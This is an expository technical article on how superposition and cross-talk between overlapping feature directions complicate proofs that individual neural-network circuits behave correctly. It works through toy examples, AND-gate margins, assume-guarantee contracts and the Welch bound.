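# Cross-talk from superposition and the verification of neural network circuits in isolation

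## Superposition, cross-talk and circuit guarantees

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features of the input than it has dimensions. The features then have to overlap, so measuring one also picks up part of the others. This contamination is called cross-talk, or interference in many papers. A network can tolerate a good deal of cross-talk and still perform well on average, but cross-talk makes it harder to prove that one small part of the network always does its job, because whatever the rest of the network is representing leaks into that part's inputs.

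The networks discussed here compute in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units that hold the results are called neurons. A layer's activation vector lists the values of its neurons for one input to the network, so a layer with d neurons has an activation vector in d-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

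### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a picture contains a dog's snout or whether a sentence is in French. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, while acknowledging that this is slightly circular.

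Most theory on the subject starts from an additive model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, also adopt. Number the features 1 to n. On a given input, feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero if the feature is absent, and it has a fixed direction vᵢ in activation space, here a vector of length one. The activation vector is the sum of the values times the directions:

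h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that trained networks do work this way. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) judge that the evidence largely supports it, citing directions that researchers have found for sentiment and refusal in language models. They also note exceptions, such as language models that represent the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures.

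To recover a feature's value from h, the simplest method is to project h onto that feature's direction. This projection is the readout, and under the additive model it comes to

⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ fⱼ)

The first term is the wanted value and the second is the cross-talk. In real networks there is also a third term for the part of the activation that the listed features don't explain. The overlap of two directions, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If all the directions were at right angles there would be no cross-talk, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions. Once n exceeds d, some overlaps must be nonzero, and the Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest of them in absolute value.

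Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, but neurons can also be polysemantic without any cross-talk between features. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along two neurons and then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so projecting onto them recovers both values perfectly. Cross-talk depends on the angle between feature directions rather than on whether individual neurons are polysemantic.

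### Why training produces overlap

Most features are plausibly sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. For example, few sentences mention any particular person, and few image patches contain a dog's head. Elhage and colleagues built small networks to study how training handles sparse features. Each input was a list of n feature values, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it by projecting onto the feature directions, adding a constant (the bias) to each readout and applying a ReLU. Some features had more weight in the loss, to imitate differences in how useful features are.

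Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition. The reason is visible in a formula that the team adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the loss behaves like the sum of two penalties. Writing Iᵢ for the importance of feature i, and letting training choose the length of each direction (length zero means that the network has dropped the feature):

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖vᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ)²

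The left-hand sum favors representing each feature, and the right-hand sum penalizes every overlap between features. In the linear case, the penalty always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the network represents the d most important features at right angles to one another and discards the rest.

The ReLU reduces the second penalty. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature, and these inputs dominate the loss. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The readout of an inactive feature j should be zero. Before the ReLU it is the overlap vⱼ · vᵢ plus a bias bⱼ, and the ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. With zero bias, a negative overlap therefore causes no error on these inputs. A slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readouts of active features. Errors remain on inputs with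 two or more active features, but those are rare.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how much superposition can reduce error. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a layer has one dimension in which to represent them. If the layer stores only the first feature, the expected squared error is p. If it stores both in opposite directions, as f₁ − f₂, a ReLU on each side recovers both features except when both are present and cancel, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.01, this reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however small p is.

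With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features fell into a few recurring shapes, including opposed pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be partly peculiar to the toy set-up, but they were more confident that superposition itself would carry over to real networks. An advantage of the toy models over trained language models is that the experimenter knows in advance what the features are.

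### Three features in a plane

The triangle is small enough to work through in full. Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Every pair has overlap −1/2. Feature values are zero or positive, and the readout is a projection followed by a ReLU.

| Active features, each at value 1 | Activation vector h | Projections onto v₁, v₂, v₃ | After the ReLU |
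|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the readout is exact at any strength because the cross-talk on the two absent features is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two equally active features, cross-talk halves each readout. If their values are unequal, the weaker feature loses a larger fraction of its value. For example, if feature 1 has value 0.4 and feature 2 has value 1, the projection onto v₁ is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so feature 1 appears absent.

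This readout fails when two features are active, but a better decoder could still recover their values. Every point in the plane is a sum of non-negative multiples of at most two of the three directions, in only one way, so a decoder that could assume at most two active features could solve for both values exactly. If all three features are equally active, however, their directions sum to zero and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input. As Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can then tell the two inputs apart. The harm from cross-talk therefore depends on how many features are active at once as well as on the angles between their directions.

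### Circuits and proofs

Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as a sub-graph of a network, consisting of features and the weights that connect them. It describes how the network gets from the features it represents at one point to others. One circuit that researchers have traced in the language model GPT-2 determines whether one number is greater than another. A detector attached to the triangle above would be a much smaller circuit. This unit would project the activation onto v₁ and fire if the result exceeded some threshold.

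Most evidence about circuits comes from running the network on a sample of inputs and checking that the proposed circuit behaves as claimed. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, even when the set is infinite. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the standard task as consisting of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical example is the claim that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The software proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

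One source of the interest in proof is AI safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped eventually to state that certain kinds of circuit do not exist anywhere in a model. They argued that an account of a model would have to hold on its full range of inputs, and outside that range too, before it could support useful statements about the model's safety. Sampling alone cannot show that an account meets this standard.

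Even in small networks, a circuit that matches the full network on sampled inputs can fail to match it on nearby ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in image classifiers by removing neurons or filters from the full network one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit's output scores stayed within a fixed tolerance of the full network's. One version of the search checked the tolerance on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof that it held throughout a neighbourhood of those inputs. Across four image datasets, the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood in between 9.5% and 46.5% of cases. The proved circuits did so in all cases, by construction, and were only slightly larger. They took between 3 and 50 minutes each to find on average, compared with under a third of a second for the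 sampled circuits.

Verification software rarely computes a network's exact range of outputs. It computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain that range, and a bound with this guarantee is called sound. Soundness is the one essential property, so the competition that Ladner and colleagues run awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even a sound result applies to an idealised network, because most of the algorithms reason about real numbers, whereas a computer runs the network in rounded arithmetic. Results very close to the boundary can differ between the idealised network and the one the computer runs.

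A sound bound is vacuous when it is too weak to rule out anything of interest, as with a proof that a classifier is right at least 0% of the time. Bounds can become loose when a method ignores how neurons are related. Suppose two neurons always hold the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but a method that bounds each neuron separately will conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. That bound is correct, but it can't prove that the difference stays below 0.5. This kind of looseness accumulates from layer to layer, and most of the effort in verification goes into reducing it.

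Software engineers have long dealt with large systems by attaching a contract to each component, which states that if the component's inputs meet an assumption, its outputs meet a guarantee. For example, suppose the detector on the triangle fires when the projection onto v₁ exceeds 1/4. The contract's assumption is that each of the three features has value 0 or 1 and at most two are active, and its guarantee is that the detector fires exactly when feature 1 is active. The guarantee holds because the projection is at least 1/2 when feature 1 is active and at most zero when it is not. Contracts are useful because they can be chained. If the guarantee of one component implies the assumption of the next, the pair is correct without re-examining either component.

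### Checking one circuit at a time

The main reason to verify circuits separately is to reduce computation. A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, and once the on–off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But the number of patterns can double with every neuron. Ten separate circuits of 20 neurons each have about ten million patterns between them, whereas a single block of 200 neurons has up to 2²⁰⁰. Good verifiers rule out most patterns without checking each one, but the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem", and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques remain limited for state-of-the-art models. If a large network were a collection of small circuits, each with its own contract, the total effort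 would grow with the number of circuits rather than exponentially with the number of neurons.

Because of cross-talk, a circuit is not fully separate from the rest of its layer. Suppose we verify the earlier detector in isolation by setting features 2 and 3 to zero. The projection onto v₁ is then exactly f₁, and a short proof establishes that the detector fires whenever f₁ is above 1/4. When the detector is back in its layer and all three features are active, it does not fire even with f₁ equal to 1. Neither the circuit nor the proof contains an error, but the proof covers only inputs where features 2 and 3 are zero, which excludes every case where cross-talk causes a failure.

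Researchers commonly isolate a circuit by patching, which means holding everything outside it at a constant, either zero or an average value. Hadad and colleagues found circuits this way, then let the outside neurons and filters take any values they could reach on a continuous range of inputs. The circuits stayed within tolerance in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the constant. These figures don't measure cross-talk alone, since some of the omitted parts may have been contributing to the task, and the experiment examined neurons and filters without identifying features. They do show that when a circuit behaves well under one fixed setting of the rest of the network, this is weak evidence that it will behave well under others.

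The same team could also certify circuits against every reachable setting of the rest of the network, but they had to give the verifier the entire network and a copy of the circuit, which removed the saving that motivated the small circuit. To keep the saving, a proof must replace the rest of the network with something much smaller. The natural candidate is an upper bound, for each readout, on how far the other features can move it. In the triangle, with values no greater than 1 and at most two features active, an active feature's readout can fall by at most 1/2, and the detector tolerates a fall of up to 3/4 when feature 1 is fully present. If a third feature can be active, the bound rises to 1, which equals the full signal.

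## What a guarantee about one circuit says about the rest of the network

An upper bound on cross-talk can stand in for the rest of the network if the proof about the circuit accepts such a bound as its premise. Write the readout of feature i as

rᵢ = fᵢ + cᵢ

where cᵢ collects the cross-talk from every other active feature, plus whatever part of the activation the listed features don't explain. The contract for a circuit then takes the following form. On every input in a stated set, if |cᵢ| stays below δ for each feature i that the circuit reads, the circuit's output is correct.

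Engineers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies it to systems that contain neural networks. To show that a system has some property P, one picks an assumption A, proves that a component has P whenever A holds, and proves separately that the rest of the system makes A true. Here P is the correctness of the circuit's output, and A is the bound δ on its cross-talk. The proof about the circuit involves only its few neurons and remains valid after any change to the rest of the network that keeps A true. Superposition makes A hard to prove because that proof involves every other feature in the layer.

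### The margin of an AND gate

Suppose a circuit should fire exactly when features 1 and 2 are both present, and each feature has value 0 or 1. The circuit adds the two readouts and fires if the sum exceeds 1.5. Without cross-talk the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so its smallest distance from the threshold, the margin, is 0.5. Cross-talk changes the sum by c₁ + c₂, and |c₁ + c₂| is less than 0.5 whenever |c₁| and |c₂| are both less than 0.25. The contract therefore holds with δ = 0.25. No larger δ works, because if both features are present and cross-talk lowers each readout by 0.25, the sum is exactly 1.5 and the circuit does not fire.

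Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, prove a general version for gates that compare a weighted sum of readouts with a threshold. The tolerance per readout is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling the weights and the threshold doesn't change the tolerance, because the margin and the effect of cross-talk both double. Moving the threshold only shifts margin from one case to another. Raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 gives the gate 0.1 more margin when one feature is present and 0.1 less when both are.

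The contract is stricter than necessary. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum, and when neither feature is present, each readout could err by almost 0.75 without harm. A proof can use this slack, but it must then track which errors occur together.

Even when each readout reveals whether its feature is present, a computation that combines the readouts can fail. Suppose the readout of an absent feature can lie anywhere from −1 to 0.9, and that of a present feature anywhere from 0.91 to 2. A threshold of 0.905 detects either feature without error. But the sum of the two readouts can reach 2.9 when only one feature is present and can drop to 1.82 when both are, so no threshold on the sum computes the AND. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that when features are separable only in this weak sense, even an extra layer of neurons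 may be unable to make their AND separable. They therefore require every readout to lie within ε of the feature's true value on every input, a condition they call ε-linear representation. This is assumption A with ε in place of δ.

### Four strengths of guarantee

How useful the contract is depends on the stated set of inputs. Suppose the AND gate shares its layer with 1,000 other features, each with value 0 or 1, and v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal. Half of the other features overlap both v₁ and v₂ by 0.02, and the other half overlap both by −0.02. Each active feature then shifts both readouts up or down by 0.02, and opposite shifts cancel. The readouts move by 0.25 or more only when one half has at least 13 more active features than the other.

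| Guarantee | What "whatever else is active" ranges over | Result for this AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pattern | Any combination of features | Fails, since all 500 upward features may be active at once |
| Every k-sparse pattern | Any combination of at most k active features | Holds up to k = 13, fails from k = 14 |
| High-probability | All patterns except a set with small total probability | Fails on fewer than 1 input in 10,000, if each other feature is active 1% of the time, independently |
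| Average | The mean over a distribution of patterns | Mean readout error of about 0.05, a fifth of the tolerance |

The guarantees for every pattern and for every k-sparse pattern are both uniform, meaning they allow no exceptions within their set. In this layer, about ten of the other features are active on a typical input. When feature 1 is present, roughly a fifth of inputs have more than 13 active features. The uniform guarantee for k = 13 does not cover these inputs, although the gate is right on nearly all of them.

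A high-probability guarantee does include those inputs, but it depends on the distribution. Suppose that 20 of the upward features always occur together, while each is still active only 1% of the time. When only feature 1 of the pair is present, the failure rate then rises from below 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. With random directions and a random set of active features, most pushes cancel, and cross-talk typically grows like the square root of k. But someone who knows the directions can look for a failing input by choosing features that all push the same way, and cross-talk then grows in proportion to k. Li and colleagues analyze a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with a threshold of 1.5, where n is vastly larger than k. The layer needs a width of order k log n to be correct on nearly all random inputs, and of order k² log n to be correct on every k-sparse input.

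A gate can fail often even when its average readout error is small. If the two readouts are exact on 80% of inputs and 0.3 too high on the rest, their mean error is 0.06, well within the tolerance, but the gate can still be wrong on a fifth of inputs. For a single yes-or-no output, the average error rate equals the probability of failure. When many gates share a layer, the average error rate can be far lower than the probability that at least one gate fails. Li and colleagues simulated a layer with about a trillion features, 1,024 of them active. At least one output was wrong in 85% of random trials, yet the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²². The average is this low because nearly all pairs consist of two absent features, and gates for such pairs almost never fail.

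The expected number of errors can mislead in the opposite direction. With an unrealistically large 2⁶⁴⁰ features, all 4,096 simulated trials were free of errors, but the expected number of wrong outputs per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Many gates use the same readout, so one very bad readout makes a huge number of them fail together. These rare failures account for the whole mean.

Published guarantees differ in strength, sometimes within the same paper. Hänni and colleagues prove that one layer can compute all pairwise ANDs on every k-sparse input, but their theorem about deep networks excludes a negligible fraction of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the average accuracy of small transformers. Hadad and colleagues certify circuits against changes in the rest of the network, but their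 guarantee is uniform only over the values that the rest can take on inputs near a few reference inputs.

### Three places where cross-talk enters

The AND gate above receives all its cross-talk through its readouts. Everything in the shared vector can contribute, including content unrelated to the gate's task. In the random model of Li and colleagues, if the features that the gates read make up only a quarter of the active directions, the layer needs four times the width. Bounding the cross-talk directly requires a list of all the features and their directions. Elhage and colleagues consider being able to produce such a list equivalent to solving superposition. Anything missing from the list ends up in the unexplained part of cᵢ, and a proof has to assign that part its worst possible value, a step Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

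Cross-talk can also arise in shared neurons, even when a circuit's inputs are clean. In a construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron receives a random subset of the features, adds their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is positive when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both feature 1 and feature 2 gives an estimate of their AND. Suppose there are ten such neurons, and two of them also receive feature 5. If features 1 and 5 are active and feature 2 is absent, those two neurons output 1, and the average is 0.2 when it should be 0. Measuring the overlaps between input directions would not reveal this error, because in this example they are all zero. With enough neurons, such coincidences make up a small enough share of the average to keep the error below ε. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler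 and Shavit, 2024) describes the same effect in its own construction, where connections that serve different outputs line up by chance and produce spurious 1s after the ReLU.

Every neuron in that construction responds to many features. As the rotated pair in the previous section showed, that alone does not cause cross-talk, but a ReLU can introduce it. In that pair the two neurons hold (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, and the readout of f₁ is their sum divided by √2. If f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, a ReLU on each neuron leaves 1/√2 and 0. The readout is then 0.5 for an absent feature, because the ReLU discards the negative value that would have cancelled the positive one. Neurons can also become polysemantic when the layer has enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles. Shi and colleagues review work in which random initialisation left several features on one neuron in such a layer.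 We therefore can't determine δ by counting the features that each neuron responds to.

Finally, a circuit writes its output into a vector that other circuits read, and the output adds to their cross-talk if its direction overlaps with the directions they read. Suppose 100 circuits should be silent but each writes 0.1 instead of 0, and each output direction overlaps a certain readout by 0.05. Together they move that readout by 0.5, which is twice what the AND gate can tolerate. Checked alone, each circuit would look correct, since 0.1 is much closer to 0 than to 1. Correct outputs also add to cross-talk. When 10 features are active, a layer that computes the AND of every pair has 45 outputs that should be 1. If each output direction overlaps some readout by 0.02 with the same sign, the readout moves by 0.9.

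A contract that only promises a correct output is therefore incomplete. It must also limit how far the circuit can move the readouts of others. If circuit j can move readout i by at most bᵢⱼ, then assumption A holds for readout i as long as

(the sum of bᵢⱼ over every other circuit j) + (the largest contribution from anything else in the vector) < δ

Each circuit's guarantee must satisfy the assumptions of the circuits that depend on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same check for software that controls physical machines. If a network's signals only move forward through its layers, this check can proceed layer by layer without circular reasoning.

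Interference in shared neurons is harder to limit by adding up a separate limit for each interfering feature, because the ReLU acts on the total input. For example, a neuron that receives features 1, 2, 5 and 6 and subtracts 1 outputs 0 when only feature 5 or only feature 6 is active, but 1 when both are. Limits measured for one interfering feature at a time would miss this.

### The argument against verifying circuits in isolation

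The case against proving things about a superposed circuit on its own has four premises:

1. A circuit reads projections of a vector that the whole layer shares.
2. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, those projections contain contributions from other features.
3. A guarantee must hold for the largest such contribution.
4. The largest contribution exceeds the circuit's margin.

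If all four premises are true, some input in the stated set can push the circuit across its threshold, and no contract of the kind above holds for that set. Often, however, only the best available upper bound on the contribution is known to exceed the margin. In that case, the circuit may still work on every input, but nobody has proved that it does. Each premise is also open to a specific objection.

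One objection to the premise that circuits read projections is that a network may process its readouts nonlinearly before using them. In the 120-degree triangle, a ReLU removed all the cross-talk when one feature was active. Shi and colleagues describe a more powerful procedure, a decoder that solves an optimisation problem to find a sparse set of feature values. With suitable feature directions, this decoder recovers the values exactly at a width proportional to k log(n/k), whereas a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k² to recover every k-sparse input to a fixed accuracy. This result does not show whether a few neurons inside a network can do anything comparable.

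Other features leak into some readouts, but perhaps not into the ones a particular circuit uses. Shi and colleagues point out that having more features than dimensions doesn't force every feature to overlap another. Features may fall into groups that are at right angles to each other, as many did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In a layer of only opposed pairs, each readout has just one possible source of cross-talk, however many features the layer represents, and a verifier could treat each pair separately. Shi and colleagues also describe a toy model with a different objective, in which training favours one large overlapping group in cases where the ReLU model forms small ones.

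How large a contribution the guarantee must cover depends on which inputs it includes. If it includes only inputs that activate at most k features, or excludes inputs in which certain features occur together, the largest contribution may be small. For example, a sentence can hardly be wholly in French and wholly in German, so a guarantee might exclude inputs in which the features for both languages are fully active. Someone then has to show that the excluded inputs never occur in the network.

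The last premise, that the contribution exceeds the margin, is most plausible when errors build up across layers. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that rounds noisy readouts back towards 0 or 1 before the next computation, which would stop the build-up. Their construction works only if the incoming cross-talk is already small, so it still requires a bound on what a single layer can add.

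## How tightly cross-talk can be bounded when features are only stored

Cross-talk is easiest to bound in a layer that only stores features, where a circuit reads each feature by projection and no two computations share neurons. The bound depends on the angles between feature directions and on the number and values of the active features.

### The smallest possible overlap

Arrange the overlaps in a table with n rows and n columns, so that the entry in row i and column j is ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. Every diagonal entry is 1, because each direction has length one. The table is the product of an n × d matrix and its transpose, so its rank is at most d, and it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. A lower limit on μ, the largest absolute overlap, follows in four steps:

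1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is n.
2. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If at most d numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/d, with equality when each number is n/d.
3. The diagonal contributes n to that total, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d.
4. There are n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, so their average square is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest square is at least the average.

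Taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For the triangle, with n = 3 and d = 2, the bound is 1/2, which equals the overlap between its directions. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) gives the conditions for equality, which are that all the overlaps have the same size and the d eigenvalues all equal n/d. As n grows, the bound approaches 1/√d from below, so it depends much more on the width of the layer than on the number of features.

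### From overlaps to cross-talk

Suppose at most k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1. Each active feature other than i moves the readout of feature i by at most μ, so

|cᵢ| ≤ kμ

If feature i is active, only k − 1 other features can interfere, and the bound is (k − 1)μ. The guarantee is uniform over k-sparse inputs, and μ has to be computed only once from the feature directions.

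Consider a layer with n = 65,536 features and d = 4,096 dimensions, or 16 features per dimension. By the Welch bound, μ is at least 0.0151. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 and a circuit treats a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5. The circuit then reads features correctly as long as cross-talk stays below 0.5.

| Active features k | Bound kμ with μ = 0.0151 | Typical cross-talk, √k × 0.0151 | Bound kμ with random directions, μ ≈ 0.097 |
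|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 33 | 0.499 | 0.09 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| All 65,536 | 990 | 3.9 | 6,400 |

At the floor, the certificate covers up to 33 active features. For the AND gate of the previous section, which tolerates less than 0.25 of cross-talk per readout, it would cover up to 16. With 100 active features the bound is 1.5 times the signal, and it is useless if every feature may be active.

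Typical cross-talk is far smaller because contributions of opposite sign cancel. At k = 100 it is about 0.15, a tenth of the bound.

The figures in the second column assume an arrangement of directions that reaches the Welch bound, and such an arrangement may not exist. *Low-Coherence Frames from Group Fourier Matrices* (2015) notes that the bound is often hard to reach and for some sizes impossible. *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) shows that real directions cannot reach the bound once n exceeds d(d + 1)/2. This limit does not exclude the example, because d(d + 1)/2 is about 8.4 million here. Random directions do much worse. The largest overlap among the two billion pairs in this layer would be about 0.097, and the certificate would cover only five active features.

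### Why a weak certificate proves little

A cross-talk bound of 1.5 on a signal of 1 can't guarantee a correct readout, but cross-talk may never get that large, because the certificate treats every pair of features as if it had the largest overlap in the layer. Suppose two features overlap by 0.9 and all other pairs are at right angles. With 100 active features, the certificate gives a bound of 90, but no readout can move by more than 0.9.

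For a known set of directions, the cross-talk on readout i can be bounded more tightly by the sum of the k largest absolute overlaps in row i of the table, which a computer finds by sorting the row. This bound is exact when values can take either sign. It is no tighter at the Welch floor, where all overlaps have the same size, because an input can line up the signs of any 100 of them and produce the full cross-talk of 1.5.

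A network can also reduce cross-talk by reading a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it, because cross-talk depends on the overlap between one feature's readout vector and another's storage direction. For example, suppose two features in a plane are stored along (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), which have an overlap of 1/2. Reading feature 1 along (1, −1/√3) gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

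*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that all the storage directions can have overlaps of about 0.9 with one another while every feature remains readable to a fixed accuracy. The construction starts from nearly orthogonal directions, then adds a multiple of one shared vector to every storage direction and a multiple of a different shared vector to every readout vector. It needs long vectors. If storage and readout vectors must all have length close to one, accurate readout requires each feature's storage and readout vectors to nearly coincide, and different features to be nearly orthogonal.

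However, separate readout vectors cannot get below the Welch floor on average. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) apply the rank argument to any linear readout scaled to respond to its own feature with strength 1. The squared response to a different feature, averaged over all pairs of features, is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). Turning this bound into an impossibility proof still requires showing that enough of these responses can add up in the same direction.

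### What every linear readout must pay

Garg and colleagues prove such a result about how wide a layer must be for some choice of storage directions and readout vectors to recover all n features to within ε on every k-sparse input with values in [−1, 1].

A width of order k² log n / ε² is enough. The proof draws the directions at random and uses the same vectors for reading. At that width all overlaps are below ε/k with high probability, and the kμ certificate does the rest. In the other direction, they prove that the width must be at least of order

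(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

with a constant that depends on ε. The theorem requires ε to be greater than √5 · k^(3/2) / √n. Shi and colleagues state the result for a fixed ε below 1/2, with k at least 2 and at most of order log n, and n sufficiently large. The two bounds nearly match, so the required width grows almost quadratically with the number of simultaneously active features. It grows only logarithmically with n, which means that for a fixed k the number of readable features can be exponential in the width.

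The lower bound relies on a theorem of Noga Alon's about tables with 1s on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere, which must have high rank. Garg and colleagues apply it to the table of responses, whose rank is at most d:

1. If d is too small, any group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair in which one feature moves the other's readout by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that a graph in which every group of that size contains a line must have many lines in total.
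3. Some readout therefore responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating these k features together moves the readout by more than ε, though its own feature is absent.

For features that are 0 or 1, and n large enough compared with k, Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order even when each readout only has to fall on the correct side of a cutoff. The bound also covers a readout followed by a bias and a ReLU, because if no cutoff on a number separates two sets of cases, no cutoff on a nondecreasing function of that number does either.

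In the example layer, with n = 65,536 and ε = 0.5, the condition on ε limits the theorem for values in [−1, 1] to k ≤ 14. Even in that range the theorem gives no definite width, because its constant is unspecified. For k = 100, a short calculation from the rank argument does give one.

Suppose every readout were accurate to within 0.5 on every input with at most 100 active features. Then, for any readout, the 100 largest responses to other features would add up to less than 0.5 in absolute value, so every remaining response would be below 0.005. The squares of the 100 largest would total less than 0.25, and the squares of the rest would total less than 65,536 × 0.005², which is about 1.6. The sum of all the squares would therefore be under 1.9.

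But the rank argument shows that some readout's squared responses to the other features must add up to at least (n − d)/d = 15 times the square of its response to its own feature. An accuracy of 0.5 allows that response to be as low as 0.5, so the sum must be at least 3.75. No choice of storage directions and linear readouts can meet both requirements. At k = 100 and this accuracy, the layer would need a width of at least about 7,700. A similar count shows that thresholded readouts of 0-or-1 features also fail at a width of 4,096.

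These impossibility results are about reading all n features, but a circuit reads only a few. If the layer gives two features a dimension each and stores the other 65,534 in the remaining 4,094 dimensions, a circuit that reads only those two has no cross-talk. The results therefore rule out a guarantee for every feature at once, but not for a particular circuit.

### Decoders that exploit sparsity

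The previous section's sparse-optimisation decoder comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. One version, basis pursuit, picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all sets that would produce the observed activation vector. With suitable directions, it needs a width of only order k log(n/k). As Shi and colleagues point out, this does not conflict with the quadratic bound, which applies to a fixed linear map. The optimisation decoder in effect identifies which features are active and accounts for their overlaps.

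This creates two difficulties for a verifier. The first is checking that the directions are suitable. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which holds when the squared length of every k-sparse combination of directions differs from the sum of its squared coefficients by at most a small fraction of that sum. Random directions have this property with high probability at the required width, but the directions in a trained network are not chosen at random.

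*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) shows that checking whether a given set of directions has the restricted isometry property is NP-hard. The obvious method, as *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) notes, is to inspect every set of up to k directions, but the example layer has more than 10³²³ sets of 100. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) proves that approximate checking is also hard for every tolerance between 0 and 1, though it leaves open how hard the check is for typical random directions.

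Coherence is easy to compute and can also certify an optimisation decoder. However, by the Welch bound, such certificates only cover on the order of √d active features, so the dimension d must again grow quadratically with the number of active features.

Linear readouts are much easier to check. Sorting one row of the overlap table gives the worst case for a projection. Borobia and colleagues show that a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently, gives the largest number of 0-or-1 features that can be active while some linear readout with a threshold can still detect a given feature on every input. In the example layer, the programme for each feature would have 131,071 unknowns and 4,096 equations.

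The verifier must also show that the network performs the decoding. A circuit normally reads features through one weighted sum and a ReLU, whereas sparse-optimisation algorithms usually repeat many rounds of correction and thresholding. If a network ran such an algorithm over several layers, a proof would have to follow every round, and each round would add more ReLU on–off patterns.

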